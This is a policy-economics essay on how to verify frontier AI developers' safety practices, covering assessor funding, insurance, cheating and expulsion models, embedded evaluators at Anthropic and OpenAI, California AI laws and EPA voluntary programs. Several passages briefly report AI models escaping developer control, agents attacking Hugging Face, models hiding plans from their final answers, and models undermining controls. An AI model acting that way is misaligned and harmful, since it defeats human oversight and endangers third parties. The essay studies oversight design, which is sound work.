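Under a plan published by Tech Policy Press, developers would no longer choose their own assessors. They would pay into a common fund, perhaps 0.05 percent of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, and the fund would select and pay the assessors. By the plan's estimate, this would cost a top company about $10 million to $50 million, roughly what large US companies pay for auditing. Assessors would have no reason to please the developers they examine, although developers might still try to influence the fund.

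Weil instead proposes compulsory insurance, with insurers doing the verifying. Insurers profit from judging risk accurately, because they pay the claims if they underestimate it and lose clients if they overestimate it. The government would set the minimum coverage and check that insurers are solvent, which wouldn't require it to judge AI models. A new frontier training run or a decision to publish a model's weights would trigger another assessment. Weil points out that Underwriters Laboratories, whose safety mark is on billions of products, began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who lost money when buildings burned.

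Insurers may not be able to see enough to do this. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, they can't tell which models their clients run or whether clients have the safety controls they claim. The cyber-insurance market took about 20 years to mature, and it never developed the checks insurers needed to make clients more careful rather than only charge them for the risk. But these clients are businesses that use AI, and an insurer with a handful of frontier developers as clients could demand much more access. It would still need people who can evaluate the models, and Weil expects it to hire them from the same pool as the IVOs.

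Insurance also stops working for the worst outcomes. Weil concedes that a catastrophe could cost more than any insurer could pay, so its possibility would hardly affect the premium. He proposes that insurers disclose their risk assessments, that public oversight of extreme risks continue, and that courts award punitive damages after near misses. He also suggests making all frontier developers share the cost when one of them causes a catastrophe. A contributor to Oxford Law Blogs (2025) expects this kind of shared liability would lead developers to share safety tools, since each would benefit if its rivals were more careful.

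Weil argues that precautions against insurable harms, such as better security and closer monitoring of AI agents, would also make catastrophes less likely. That is plausible for a model that escapes its developer's control, because it might cause smaller accidents first. It is less convincing for biological weapons, where an insurer may have no small accidents to learn from.

### Victims who are not customers

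The test of strictness used so far, whether the people who use a certificate believe it, is wrong for catastrophic risk because most of the potential victims are not customers. Weil illustrates this with Underwriters Laboratories. Manufacturers now pay it directly, and the arrangement still works because the people who buy a toaster are usually the ones it might burn. But a rogue AI model could attack a company that has never dealt with the model's developer.

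The 70 percent in the first example reflects what customers stand to lose. Suppose a customer gains $3 million from using a developer with adequate safeguards, and loses an average of $7 million if the safeguards are inadequate. The customer breaks even when it is 70 percent confident that the safeguards are adequate. Now suppose inadequate safeguards also cause an average of $90 million of harm to other people. If that harm is counted, using the developer is worthwhile only above 97 percent confidence.

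Compulsory insurance would close part of the gap. If the developer's insurer had to pay $20 million of the harm to others, and the price of the model included that expected cost, the customer would behave as if its own loss were $27 million.

| Losses that affect the customer's decision | Confidence needed | Inadequate developers that can pass | Undeserved certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own ($7 million) | 70% | 29% | 30% |
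| Its own and the insured harm ($27 million) | 90% | 7% | 10% |
| All harm ($97 million) | 97% | 2% | 3% |

A certifier that customers fully believe may therefore pass about fourteen times as many inadequate developers as it should. Even the last column could understate the danger, because a few developers with undeserved certificates could account for most of the risk.

Lerner and Tirole find that regulation often can't improve on the applicant's own choice of certifier. But their model includes only applicants, certifiers and users. A government that also cares about bystanders has a reason to overrule the applicant's choice. It could refuse to license any verifier that passes more than 2 percent of inadequate developers in its tests. Developers would then need a reason other than sales to accept the extra strictness.

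## Checking, expulsion and the incentive to cheat

A certified developer can still cut corners if it thinks the verifier won't notice. A stricter standard makes this more tempting because ignoring it saves more money. Darnall, Ji and Potoski (2014), in *The Institutional Design of Voluntary Environmental Programs*, compared the rules of more than 400 programs and concluded that weak monitoring and enforcement let firms shirk even where the standard was strong.

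### When honesty pays

Van 't Veld and Kotchen work out how much membership must be worth before firms will comply. In each period the club catches a cheating member with probability *q* and expels it permanently. An honest member's net gain per period, *R*, is the price premium minus what it pays for compliance, its share of the club's running costs and the checking. If a firm values a dollar next period at *δ* dollars today, honest membership is worth *V* = *R*/(1 − *δ*).

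Cheating for one period saves the compliance cost, *αθ*. The cheat keeps this saving and its membership with probability 1 − *q*, and otherwise gets nothing. Honesty therefore pays if *V* ≥ (1 − *q*)(*V* + *αθ*), which rearranges to

*R* ≥ *x* × *αθ*, where *x* = (1 − *δ*)(1 − *q*)/*q*

This no-cheating condition is stricter than the participation constraint, which any gain above zero satisfies. With *δ* = 0.9, *x* is 0.9 when the verifier catches one cheat in ten, 0.4 when it catches one in five and 0.1 when it catches half. If compliance costs a developer $50 million a year, membership must leave it $45 million better off when the verifier catches one cheat in ten, and $5 million better off when it catches half.

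The most protective standard in the earlier numerical example was about 11. Adding this condition to the example shows how much inspection matters. The table assumes that checking is free and that *δ* = 0.9.

| Chance of catching a cheat | *x* | Most protective standard *θ* | Members *n* | Protection *nθ* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 11 | 21 | 234 |
| 50% | 0.1 | 9.2 | 20 | 185 |
| 20% | 0.4 | 5.5 | 18 | 100 |
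| 10% | 0.9 | 2.8 | 16 | 45 |

A sponsor that catches one cheat in five should set its standard at half the level it could enforce with perfect checking. If it insisted on a standard of 11 anyway, every member would do better by cheating, so none would meet it.

Frontier developers may also be less patient than *δ* = 0.9 implies. A company that expects the next two years to decide who leads the industry will care less about its standing afterwards. If *δ* is 0.5 and the verifier catches half of all cheats, the required *x* rises from 0.1 to 0.5. More frequent checks reduce it. At *δ* = 0.9, checking every quarter instead of every year, with the same 20 percent chance of detection each time, cuts *x* from 0.4 to about 0.1, as long as each check has a fresh chance of finding what earlier ones missed.

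### When more checking costs members

Better detection lets a club hold more members. The club can grow only until rising running costs cut each member's gain to the minimum that keeps members honest, and better detection lowers that minimum. In the example, at a standard of 8, the club can hold 22 honest members if it catches half of all cheats and 25 if it catches all of them.

But members also pay for the checking. If *m* is the cost per member of catching cheats with certainty, and a chance of *q* costs *mq*, Van 't Veld and Kotchen's equations imply that more checking enlarges the club only while

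*m* < (1 − *δ*)*αθ*/*q*²

As *q* rises, the right side shrinks quickly at first and then more slowly. Raising the chance of detection from 10 to 20 percent reduces the temptation to cheat far more than raising it from 80 to 90. With *δ* = 0.9, the club should aim to catch every cheat if doing so costs less than a tenth as much as compliance. If it costs 40 percent as much, the club is largest when it catches half of all cheats.

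A government or charity could pay the verifier's fee. For a frontier developer, though, letting outsiders see its secrets is probably a bigger burden than the fee.

The model also depends on whether customers learn about expulsions. If they don't, and any firm that claims to meet the standard can join, firms keep joining to cheat. Customers expect this and trust the label only if checking is perfect. If customers see expulsions, they abandon a scheme whose members have started cheating, so outside firms have no reason to join once the scheme is so large that cheating would be more profitable than honesty. A scheme with imperfect checking therefore has to publish what it finds if customers are to trust its label.

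### Expulsion as the limit of punishment

A club may be unable to make up for weak checking with a heavier penalty. Van 't Veld and Kotchen point out that expulsion may be the only penalty a voluntary program has, since a member can avoid any other by leaving. A developer whose membership is worth $60 million would resign rather than pay a $100 million fine. The sponsor can deter cheating more strongly by making membership more valuable, or by taking a deposit in advance that cheats forfeit. Heavier punishment has to come from the law, which a developer cannot escape by leaving a scheme. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026 over what he called a loss of control in about 80 incidents, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

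Expulsion also hurts the sponsor, because the scheme stops covering a developer just after the verifier has found a problem there. The sponsor will be tempted to settle instead of expelling the developer, and members will know it. Van 't Veld and Kotchen's model assumes that the club commits to its penalties beforehand, for example by handing enforcement to an outside auditor. Suspending a certificate until the developer fixes the problem would be a smaller penalty, but a sponsor might be more willing to use it.

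Their model also assumes that the club never expels an honest member, but AI testing is too unreliable for that assumption to hold. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, says it is very hard to know whether test results hold outside the test setting. A verifier could miss a dangerous model or fail a safe one.

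Suppose an honest member faces a 5 percent chance of wrongful expulsion in each period. With *δ* = 0.9, this cuts the value of its membership by about a third. Honesty also protects it less against expulsion. The gain needed to prevent cheating, *x*, therefore rises from 0.4 to 0.77 if the verifier catches one cheat in five. A wrongly expelled developer might end up worse off than if it had never joined, because customers would take its expulsion as proof of cheating. Some careful developers would therefore stay out. Appeals and second tests would reassure them, but would also give real cheats more time to hide the evidence.

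### Three ways to check a frontier developer

A verifier can read a developer's documents, test its models or work inside the company. Nobody has measured how often each method catches a violation, so the last column of the table is a judgment.

| Method | Cost | What outsiders see | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document review | A few reviewers, and staff time to answer questions | Unpublished passages and internal reviews | Low for anything the developer leaves out |
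| Test access | Evaluators, computing power and technical support | Unreleased models and their reasoning | Better for dangerous abilities than for behavior that appears only outside tests |
| Evaluators inside the company | Long-term staff, offices and equipment | Possibly code, training data and internal decisions | Highest, if they can follow their own leads |

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, used the first two methods in early 2026 and later began using the third. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR examined part of an Anthropic risk report. Its staff saw five passages that the public version omits and a draft of an internal review, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of their questions. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public report in line with the review. A document reviewer can correct a weak argument in this way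 but is unlikely to discover an incident that nobody mentioned.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR test their most capable internal models and read the raw reasoning that the models write out as they work. That reasoning can reveal a plan that a model leaves out of its final answer. But this kind of testing works best when the model doesn't recognize that it is being tested, and it cannot show what the developer's staff decided to do with the results.

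Embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's, could see both. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says they can watch models being trained, follow decisions about them and speak directly to staff. But in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that six people cannot audit a frontier lab and will spend most of their time just keeping up. He sells security services, but his point about the size of the team is hard to dispute.

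Secrecy is the other obstacle. Developers worry that evaluators could take valuable information to rivals, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. They have discussed having their own employees watch the evaluators, and barring evaluators from working at two labs at once. The first measure would make staff less likely to speak freely. The second would require a separate team for each developer, when few people are qualified to do the work.

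### What became of the September commitments

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outsiders "employee-like access."

Anthropic first chose the consulting company Accenture as an embedded evaluator, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such evaluations. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the work and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess.

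The companies and evaluators then disagreed about publication. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings without editorial control, but people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies were still seeking strict control on October 5. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports.

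According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and internal tools on October 15. Anthropic's staff can talk to them as they would to colleagues, except about customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. The company can require redactions in narrow categories but cannot block a report, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that METR is the only evaluator with terms this generous. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, does narrower reviews and needs the company's approval to publish.

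OpenAI's terms, announced on November 16, are tighter. It signed agreements with METR, the evaluators Apollo Research and Transluce, and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models. Six people from Apollo will spend four months examining whether models try to undermine the controls on them. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that the six may speak only to staff OpenAI has authorized. They cannot publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently. A critic quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) says that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages.

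*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week assessment by Transluce, due to start in early December. Transluce takes no payment, OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access. OpenAI responds to such criticism that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to admit them, but concludes that OpenAI has not met Altman's commitment, which Transluce's own description supports.

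Both companies have probably raised the chance of detection, but neither has a certificate to lose. Bad publicity is the main penalty, so the right to publish matters as much as access. OpenAI's most dangerous model might be one it uses only internally. If Transluce found a serious problem in such a model, it could tell the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but customers and insurers would not learn about it from the report.

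### Paying verifiers to look

Van 't Veld and Kotchen treat detection as something a club can buy, but a verifier decides how hard to look. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) shows how paying the verifier for each violation it catches can fail to solve this problem, and proposes a different payment.

They simulate 50 private regulators and 50 AI companies in a regulatory market like Hadfield and Clark's, where every company must use a regulator. In their main example, a regulator can spend 1 unit on good methods, which catch an unsafe company 60 percent of the time, or spend nothing and catch nobody. Companies see the regulator's choice before deciding how safe to be. Regulators and companies then tend to copy their most successful peers.

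If the government pays regulators only for catching unsafe companies, a regulator with good methods scares its companies into being safe. It then has nobody to catch and is 1 unit worse off than a regulator that did nothing. Regulators therefore stop investing in good methods, and companies go back to being unsafe.

Bova and colleagues would instead pay regulators whether or not they catch anyone, and take the money back if they miss unsafe conduct. With a payment of 1.2 per company, a regulator with good methods keeps 0.2 after its costs. One that spends nothing loses the payment, because its companies cut corners and it fails to catch them. If bad methods catch nobody, the payment only has to exceed the extra cost of good ones. But once companies are safe out of habit, a regulator that spends nothing keeps the payment too, and some regulators become complacent. A much larger payment would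 keep more of them investing in good methods, but would also slow companies down when the risk is low.

Harsher punishment can have a similar side effect. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?*, a theoretical paper on delegated monitoring, finds that heavier fines can narrow the range of effort an authority can get from its monitors, so deterrence may fall.

The proposal works only if the government can find what regulators missed. The government would not have to inspect every company, because it could reuse the planted-weakness tests suggested for licensed verifiers and take back the payment from any regulator that failed.

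Unlike a voluntary verifier, the regulators in the simulation can also slow down an unsafe company's development, and the company cannot opt out. In a voluntary scheme, a developer that wanted to cut corners could leave as soon as its verifier improved. Paying verifiers well would raise the chance of detection, but the developer would stay only if membership were worth enough to it.

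## Rewards and threats that make a strict standard worth joining

Customers may not pay enough to keep a developer complying with a strict scheme, particularly if the scheme protects mainly against catastrophes. Governments and insurers can make membership more valuable by offering benefits only to members. A legislature can also make staying out less attractive by threatening to pass a law.

### How a reward raises the standard

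Suppose each member of a green club receives a benefit worth *b* on top of what customers pay. The equation for the last firm to join becomes

*f*(*θ*) + *b* − *αθ* − *c*(*n*) = 0

In the earlier numerical example, a benefit of 2 raises the standard that gives the most total protection from about 11 to about 14. At that standard, membership rises from 21 to 24 and total protection from 234 to 336. The benefit also raises the standard at which the club collapses from 13.9 to 17.9. A sponsor that added the benefit but left the standard at 11 would attract more firms (28) but get less total protection (309) than one that raised the standard to 14.

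If customers pay nothing for protection against catastrophes, the reward has to cover the full cost of joining and complying. A developer that receives a benefit worth $60 million a year and pays $10 million toward running the scheme will join if compliance costs up to $50 million, but it may still cheat. If the verifier catches one cheat in five and the developer values next year's money at 90 percent of this year's, complying is more profitable than cheating only if compliance costs less than about $36 million. If the verifier catches half of all cheats, the limit rises to about $45 million.

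None of this works if outsiders receive the benefit too, or if members keep it after failing a check.

### What a scheme can offer

Legal protection is worth most to the developers that expect to lose most in court. These are probably the ones with many users or weak safeguards, so this reward should attract the companies a sponsor most wants to cover, though the protection also removes one of their reasons to be careful.

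Government contracts are a safer reward, but a state may not buy enough to influence a frontier developer. In March 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered two state departments to recommend certifications that the state could write into its contracts for AI products. Ropes & Gray's *Newsom Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Vendor Certification and Procurement Framework* (2026) calls the order legally modest. Vendors would attest to their own practices, and a developer that refused would lose only one customer. A national government could demand much more than a state.

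An insurer can afford to cut a developer's premium only by as much as certification reduces its claims. This keeps the reward in line with the safety that certification adds, at least for the harms the policy covers.

Regulators can also inspect members less often. The US workplace-safety agency does this in its Voluntary Protection Programs for firms that already exceed its standards, according to Resources for the Future's *Voluntary Incentives Are No Shortcut to Pollution Abatement*. The firms that qualify most easily have the least to change, although the agency can then send more inspectors to more dangerous workplaces. The EPA's Performance Track program offered less frequent reporting and faster permit reviews, as Innes and Sam (2008) note. Frontier developers in the United States face few inspections that a regulator could lighten, so this reward would be worth little to them unless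 lawmakers made audits compulsory.

### The threat of a law

Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, attribute voluntary agreements in the German energy industry to the threat of a carbon tax, and similar agreements in Norway to the threat of a packaging tax.

Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, model a regulator that negotiates with a single polluting firm. If the talks fail, the legislature may impose a standard. The firm compares what the agreement would certainly cost with what the law would cost if it passed, multiplied by the chance that it passes. For a firm that has done nothing so far, the condition for agreeing is

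cost of the voluntary standard ≤ chance of the law × cost of the legislated standard

Suppose a bill with a 30 percent chance of passing would impose a standard of 10, which would cost the firm 120. The firm's expected cost is 0.3 × 120 = 36, so it will accept a voluntary standard that costs up to 36. If a voluntary standard of *s* costs *s*², the strictest one it will accept is 6. If the bill's chance of passing rises to 60 percent, the firm's expected cost rises to 72, and it will accept a standard of up to about 8.5.

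A voluntary standard of 10 would cost the firm only 100, because an agreement lets it find its own cheapest methods. At that cost, the firm would agree to the full standard of 10 once the bill had an 83 percent chance of passing. Segerson and Miceli similarly find that a high enough chance of legislation can raise the agreement to the best level for society, though it might not.

The agreement looks like a good deal for the public. A 30 percent chance of a standard of 10 gives an average standard of 3, but the firm will accept a standard as high as 6. The last steps up to 10 are the most expensive, so the firm will pay a lot to avoid even a modest chance of them. However, a regulator that cared only about the average would settle for anything above 3, so the agreed standard could fall anywhere between 3 and 6, depending on who bargains better.

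Averages can also mislead when the risk is catastrophic. Suppose only a standard of 8 or more would stop a hostile state from stealing a model. An agreement at 6 would give no protection against theft, while the bill would have had a 30% chance of providing it. If the agreement ended the bill's chances, the public would be worse off.

A firm can weaken the threat of a law by improving its conduct before it negotiates with the regulator. In Fleckinger and Glachant (2010), *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate*, the regulator then has less to gain from a law and puts less effort into getting one passed. Suppose the firm in the example adopts a standard of 2 on its own, at a cost of 4, and the bill's chance of passing falls from 30 to 20 percent. If talks failed, the firm would now expect to pay 0.2 × 120 + 0.8 × 4 ≈ 27, so the strictest standard it will accept falls from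 6 to 5.2. Fleckinger and Glachant find that early action makes society worse off when an agreement follows, but better off when the regulator can only legislate.

The promises AI companies made in September 2026 may have had this effect, but they did not stop a California panel from recommending compulsory rules two months later.

A stricter bill is not always a stronger threat, because it gives companies more reason to lobby against it. In *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats*, competing green and polluter lobbies determine the bill's chance of passing. If a legislated standard of 12 would cost a firm 170 but had a 15 percent chance of passing, the firm would pay about 25 to avoid it and would accept a voluntary standard no higher than 5.

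### Several developers facing one threat

A law usually applies to a whole industry, so a company can benefit when other companies prevent one. Dawson and Segerson show this with two identical firms that each emit 10 units of pollution and earn $100. Cutting emissions by x units costs a firm x² dollars. The regulator wants total emissions to fall from 20 units to 16, and will tax both firms $4 a unit if they don't reach that target voluntarily. The table gives each firm's profit, with firm 1's first.

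| | Firm 2 joins | Firm 2 stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 joins | $96, $96 | $84, $100 |
| Firm 1 stays out | $100, $84 | $64, $64 |

If both join, each cuts 2 units, but either firm could then do better by staying out and letting the other cut all 4. If neither joins, both pay the tax, and either would do better by joining. So in the stable outcome, one firm joins and the other free-rides. The industry meets the target, but at a total cost of $16 instead of the $8 it would cost if the firms shared the work. When the target is 12 units instead of 16, the lone member earns only $36, the same as under the tax, so nobody joining is also a stable outcome.

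The general model, with many identical firms, gives a similar result. Some firms join, the rest free-ride, and the industry still meets the target. This is less reassuring for AI because one developer's extra precautions don't stop another developer's model from escaping, whereas one polluter can make up for another by cutting more. If a legislature judged the industry by its worst accident, careful members could pay for a strict scheme and still face the threatened law.

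Free riding also lowers the standard that developers will accept. Suppose the bill has a 30 percent chance of passing and would cost each of five developers 120, and each developer that joins a scheme lowers that chance by 6 percentage points. If all five join, each avoids an expected cost of 36. But once four have joined, the fifth avoids only 0.06 × 120 = 7.2 by joining, so it will refuse any standard above 2.7.

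A legislature could solve this problem by applying the law only to developers outside the scheme, making exemption a benefit reserved for members. Each developer would then avoid the full 36 by joining, whatever the others did, and would accept a standard of 6.

### What the laws offer developers

The 2025 draft of California's SB 813 offered developers a large reward for certification. Under the version summarized in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the attorney general would have approved private bodies to certify AI models, and each body would have needed a plan for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and models that act on their own. If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise.

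Newsom signed SB 813 on September 9, 2026, after the legislature passed a version without a liability shield. Under the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), audits are voluntary. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under a standard identified by the state is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. Gabriel Weil's AI Frontiers essay, which predates the signing, says the bill failed.

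That is a much smaller reward, and Mondaq calls the meaning of the phrase unclear. The phrase refers to having an audit, not to getting a good result. An audit could therefore hurt a developer in court if it found a flaw that the developer didn't fix. The companion law, AB 1405, makes this more likely because it requires auditors to record any deficiencies and the measures to fix them, and to keep their reports for at least ten years. Developers with good safeguards might welcome such a record, but it would give those with poor safeguards, whom the public most needs the scheme to cover, a reason to stay out.

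A mid-2026 version of SB 813, as described by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, would have created both minimum safety standards and advanced ones for systems that substantially exceed legal requirements. The enacted law drops this idea. It sets rules for the verifiers but leaves open how much they should demand of a developer.

AB 1405 puts its duties on auditors. From January 2029, anyone who sells audits of compliance with California's AI laws must register with the state. Auditors may not check their own earlier work or assign anyone to an audit who was responsible for the audited matter at the developer in the previous 12 months. Developers don't have to buy an audit, but those that do get a more credible one.

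Executive Order N-9-26, which Newsom signed on September 18, speeds up both laws. The state must publish its criteria for IVOs by May 1, 2027, and complete key work on the registry by December 1, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026). The order places no requirements on developers, but it directs state agencies to study whether the law should.

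The agencies' November report recommends requiring large developers to meet state standards throughout development, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* (2026). Licensed IVOs would test their models and give regulators unredacted findings, and officials could order a developer to halt a model when they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe. The recommendations have no legal force until the legislature acts, and members can introduce bills from December 7, as CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports. Newsom's elected successor, Xavier Becerra, will then decide whether to sign any that pass.

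Connecticut's pilot is closer to the original SB 813, since its certificates carry weight in court. The federal FRONTIER Act would be compulsory. Members of both parties introduced it in the House in July 2026, and its IVOs would report to federal overseers. Illinois has also made audits compulsory, starting in 2028.

| Measure | What the developer gains | What it has to do | Can it refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
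| SB 813, 2025 draft (replaced) | Courts presume that it took reasonable care | Have its model certified | Yes |
| SB 813 as enacted | Courts can take the audit into account | Undergo an audit | Yes |
| AB 1405 | An auditor with fewer conflicts of interest | Nothing, since the duties fall on auditors | Yes |
| Executive Order N-9-26 | Nothing | Nothing | There is nothing to refuse |
| Connecticut's pilot | Help in court, short of a full shield | Get a certificate from one of up to five approved IVOs | Yes |
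| FRONTIER Act (a bill) | It can comply with the law | Retain a licensed IVO | No |
| Illinois's mandate, from 2028 | It can comply with the law | Undergo an audit | No |

In Segerson and Miceli's terms, California has increased the threat without offering a deal. The November report makes a strict law more likely, but the state has not promised to exempt developers that voluntarily hire an independent verification organization. A developer that expects the law to pass gains little from joining early, apart from practice. SB 813 does direct the state to accept audits done for substantially similar requirements where practicable, which would save a developer from paying for two audits. The state would make a stronger offer if it counted certification under a strict scheme as compliance with the new law.

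If the law required every large developer to undergo an audit, a certificate that only confirmed the audit would add no safety. A voluntary scheme would then be useful only if it demanded more than the law.

### When a reward lowers care

California never tried the shield in the 2025 draft, so there is no record of how developers would have responded to it. An example with invented numbers shows what to expect. Suppose taking care at level *s* costs a developer *s*², and its models then cause expected harm of 200 − 20*s*. Courts make it pay for half of the harm. Its total cost is

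*s*² + 0.5 × (200 − 20*s*)

which is lowest at *s* = 5. The developer then spends 25 on care and 50 on damages, or 75 in all. Now a scheme offers complete protection from lawsuits to any developer that meets its standard. The developer joins if meeting the standard costs less than 75.

| Scheme's standard | Does it join? | Care it takes | Expected harm | Harm that victims bear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
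| No scheme | – | 5 | 100 | 50 |
| 3 | Yes | 3 | 140 | 140 |
| 6 | Yes | 6 | 80 | 80 |
| 8 | Yes | 8 | 40 | 40 |
| 9 | No | 5 | 100 | 50 |

A liability shield attached to a standard of 3 makes the developer less careful than it was before. A standard of 6 prevents some harm but leaves victims worse off as a group, because nobody compensates them for the harm that remains. Victims as a group are better off only if the standard is above 7.5, and the developer refuses any standard above about 8.7.

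A partial shield is safer than a complete one. Suppose a certified developer pays for a quarter of the harm it causes. At a standard of 8, it spends 64 on care and 10 on damages, which is still less than the 75 it would pay by staying out, so it joins. Victims bear 30 instead of 40. The partial shield supports almost as strict a standard because a developer that meets a high standard causes little harm to be sued for. If the standard turned out to require nothing, the developer would still take care at a level of 2.5, whereas under a complete shield it would have no reason to take any. This favors an arrangement like Connecticut's over full immunity, provided that its verifiers demand enough.

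Protection from lawsuits is a weaker reason to join a strict scheme when the harm is catastrophic, because a company can't pay more than it owns. Courts might recover only a tenth of the damage. In the example, the developer would then choose a care level of only 1 without a scheme, so a shield would remove little care. But the developer would accept the shield only with a standard below about 4.4.

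Large rewards can also go to developers that change nothing. Suppose five developers operate at levels of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 8, and a scheme requires 6. A reward worth 15 attracts the three that already qualify and adds no safety. A reward of 25 also brings in the developer at 4, which must spend 20 more to qualify. The developer at 2 must spend 32 more, so to attract it the sponsor or the public has to give more than 32 to each of the five, three of which would have met the standard anyway.

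Rewards large enough to attract the least careful developer could be worth the expense, because that developer may account for the largest share of the risk. Paying developers only for improvement would cost less, but it would give them a reason to be careless before they joined.

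## What membership figures from environmental programs and treaties show

In the economic models, a larger reward lets a sponsor demand more without losing members. The EPA has run dozens of voluntary programs with different rewards and demands. Coglianese and Nash compared them and found that the programs with the best rewards tended to have the fewest members.

### Three EPA programs

| Program | What joining took | What members received | Members |
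|---|---|---|---|
| 33/50 (1991) | A short letter promising some reduction in toxic releases | A certificate of appreciation | Over 1,300 |
| Performance Track (2000) | A 29-page application, screening by the EPA and an 11-page report each year | Publicity, low priority for routine inspections and lighter reporting | 533 in April 2008 |
| Project XL (1995) | A negotiated agreement, which took 26 months on average | Waivers from particular regulations | About 50 |

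Performance Track was for individual facilities, such as factories. An applicant needed an independently assessed environmental management system and a clean compliance record, and had to promise four further improvements over three years. EPA staff visited about a tenth of the members each year.

The EPA's Project XL offered to waive almost any rule for a facility that could get better environmental results another way. State regulators, community groups and environmental groups joined the negotiations, and the EPA then wrote a special regulation for the site. Eleven early proposals cost companies an average of about $350,000 each, half of it for dealing with the EPA. President Clinton had said that the agency would complete 50 agreements in the first year, but it took five years. Intel's waivers spared it 30 to 50 permit reviews a year and saved it an estimated several million dollars,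 but most companies probably had less to gain.

These counts are hard to compare. The 33/50 members were about 13 percent of the 10,000 eligible companies. Nobody knows how many facilities qualified for Performance Track, because no database listed them. If fewer than about 4,100 qualified, a larger share joined than in 33/50. The EPA also recruited differently for the two programs, inviting about 8,000 companies to join 33/50 but sending many of its Performance Track mailings to outdated addresses.

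The gap between 33/50 and Performance Track would probably be wider if measured by members' pollution instead of their number. The EPA approached the largest polluters first for 33/50, and 328 of the first 600 companies joined. About half of Performance Track's facilities held no major environmental permit, which suggests that many of them had little pollution to cut.

A comparison with ISO 14001, the private standard for environmental management, avoids some of these problems. Nearly 5,600 US facilities held an ISO 14001 certificate and so already met one of Performance Track's main requirements. EPA staff routinely contacted these facilities, yet Performance Track had only about a tenth as many members. Coglianese and Nash report that many managers found the application and annual report too burdensome.

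Much of that burden was paperwork and negotiation rather than a higher standard. About two-thirds of the improvements that Performance Track members promised were in areas such as energy and water use, where they would also save money. In 2007 the EPA's inspector general found that some members did worse than their sector's average on legal compliance or toxic releases. A burdensome entry procedure can therefore reduce a scheme's membership without getting much more protection from the remaining members.

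### Twenty-nine programs

Coglianese and Nash then looked at every national EPA program that existed in 2004 and admitted organizations as members in return for a commitment. They found 29, and three researchers scored each one's entry requirements on a three-point scale:

1. The applicant sends a short note or brief form that makes a commitment.
2. The applicant also describes or carries out some action. One program for employers used a three-page checklist about how staff traveled to work.
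3. The applicant also goes through training or screening. Sustainable Futures, a program for chemical companies, required two and a half days of training and at least five risk assessments of new chemicals.

The researchers had tried a five-point scale, but many programs' requirements were too similar to separate. They also scored rewards from 1 to 3. A score of 2 meant the usual public recognition, a logo or plaque, and technical help, and a score of 3 generally meant some relief from regulation. The grid shows how many programs had each combination of scores. The counts add up to 28, one short of the full set.

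| Entry requirements | Low reward | Medium reward | High reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Medium | 0 | 18 | 1 |
| High | 0 | 0 | 3 |

None of the programs that were easy to enter offered a high reward, while all three of the hardest to enter did. Programs that were harder to enter had fewer members on average, even after accounting for their age.

That average depends heavily on SunWise, a program that teaches schoolchildren about the dangers of sun exposure. It had about 13,000 members and required little more than an online form. SunWise alone would bring the average for the six programs with the easiest entry above 2,000 members, even if the other five had none. By contrast, Sustainable Futures had qualified three businesses after almost three years. Across all the programs, the average was 157 members per year of operation, with a standard deviation of 495. Without the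 largest and smallest programs, the average was 72.

Coglianese and Nash did not control for the number of organizations that could have joined, the cost of the action each program encouraged, or how hard the EPA promoted it. They say they cannot tell how much of the variation in membership comes from entry requirements. Some strict programs were open to few organizations, which would exaggerate the effect of strictness. But the strict programs also had better rewards, which should have attracted members and hidden part of the effect.

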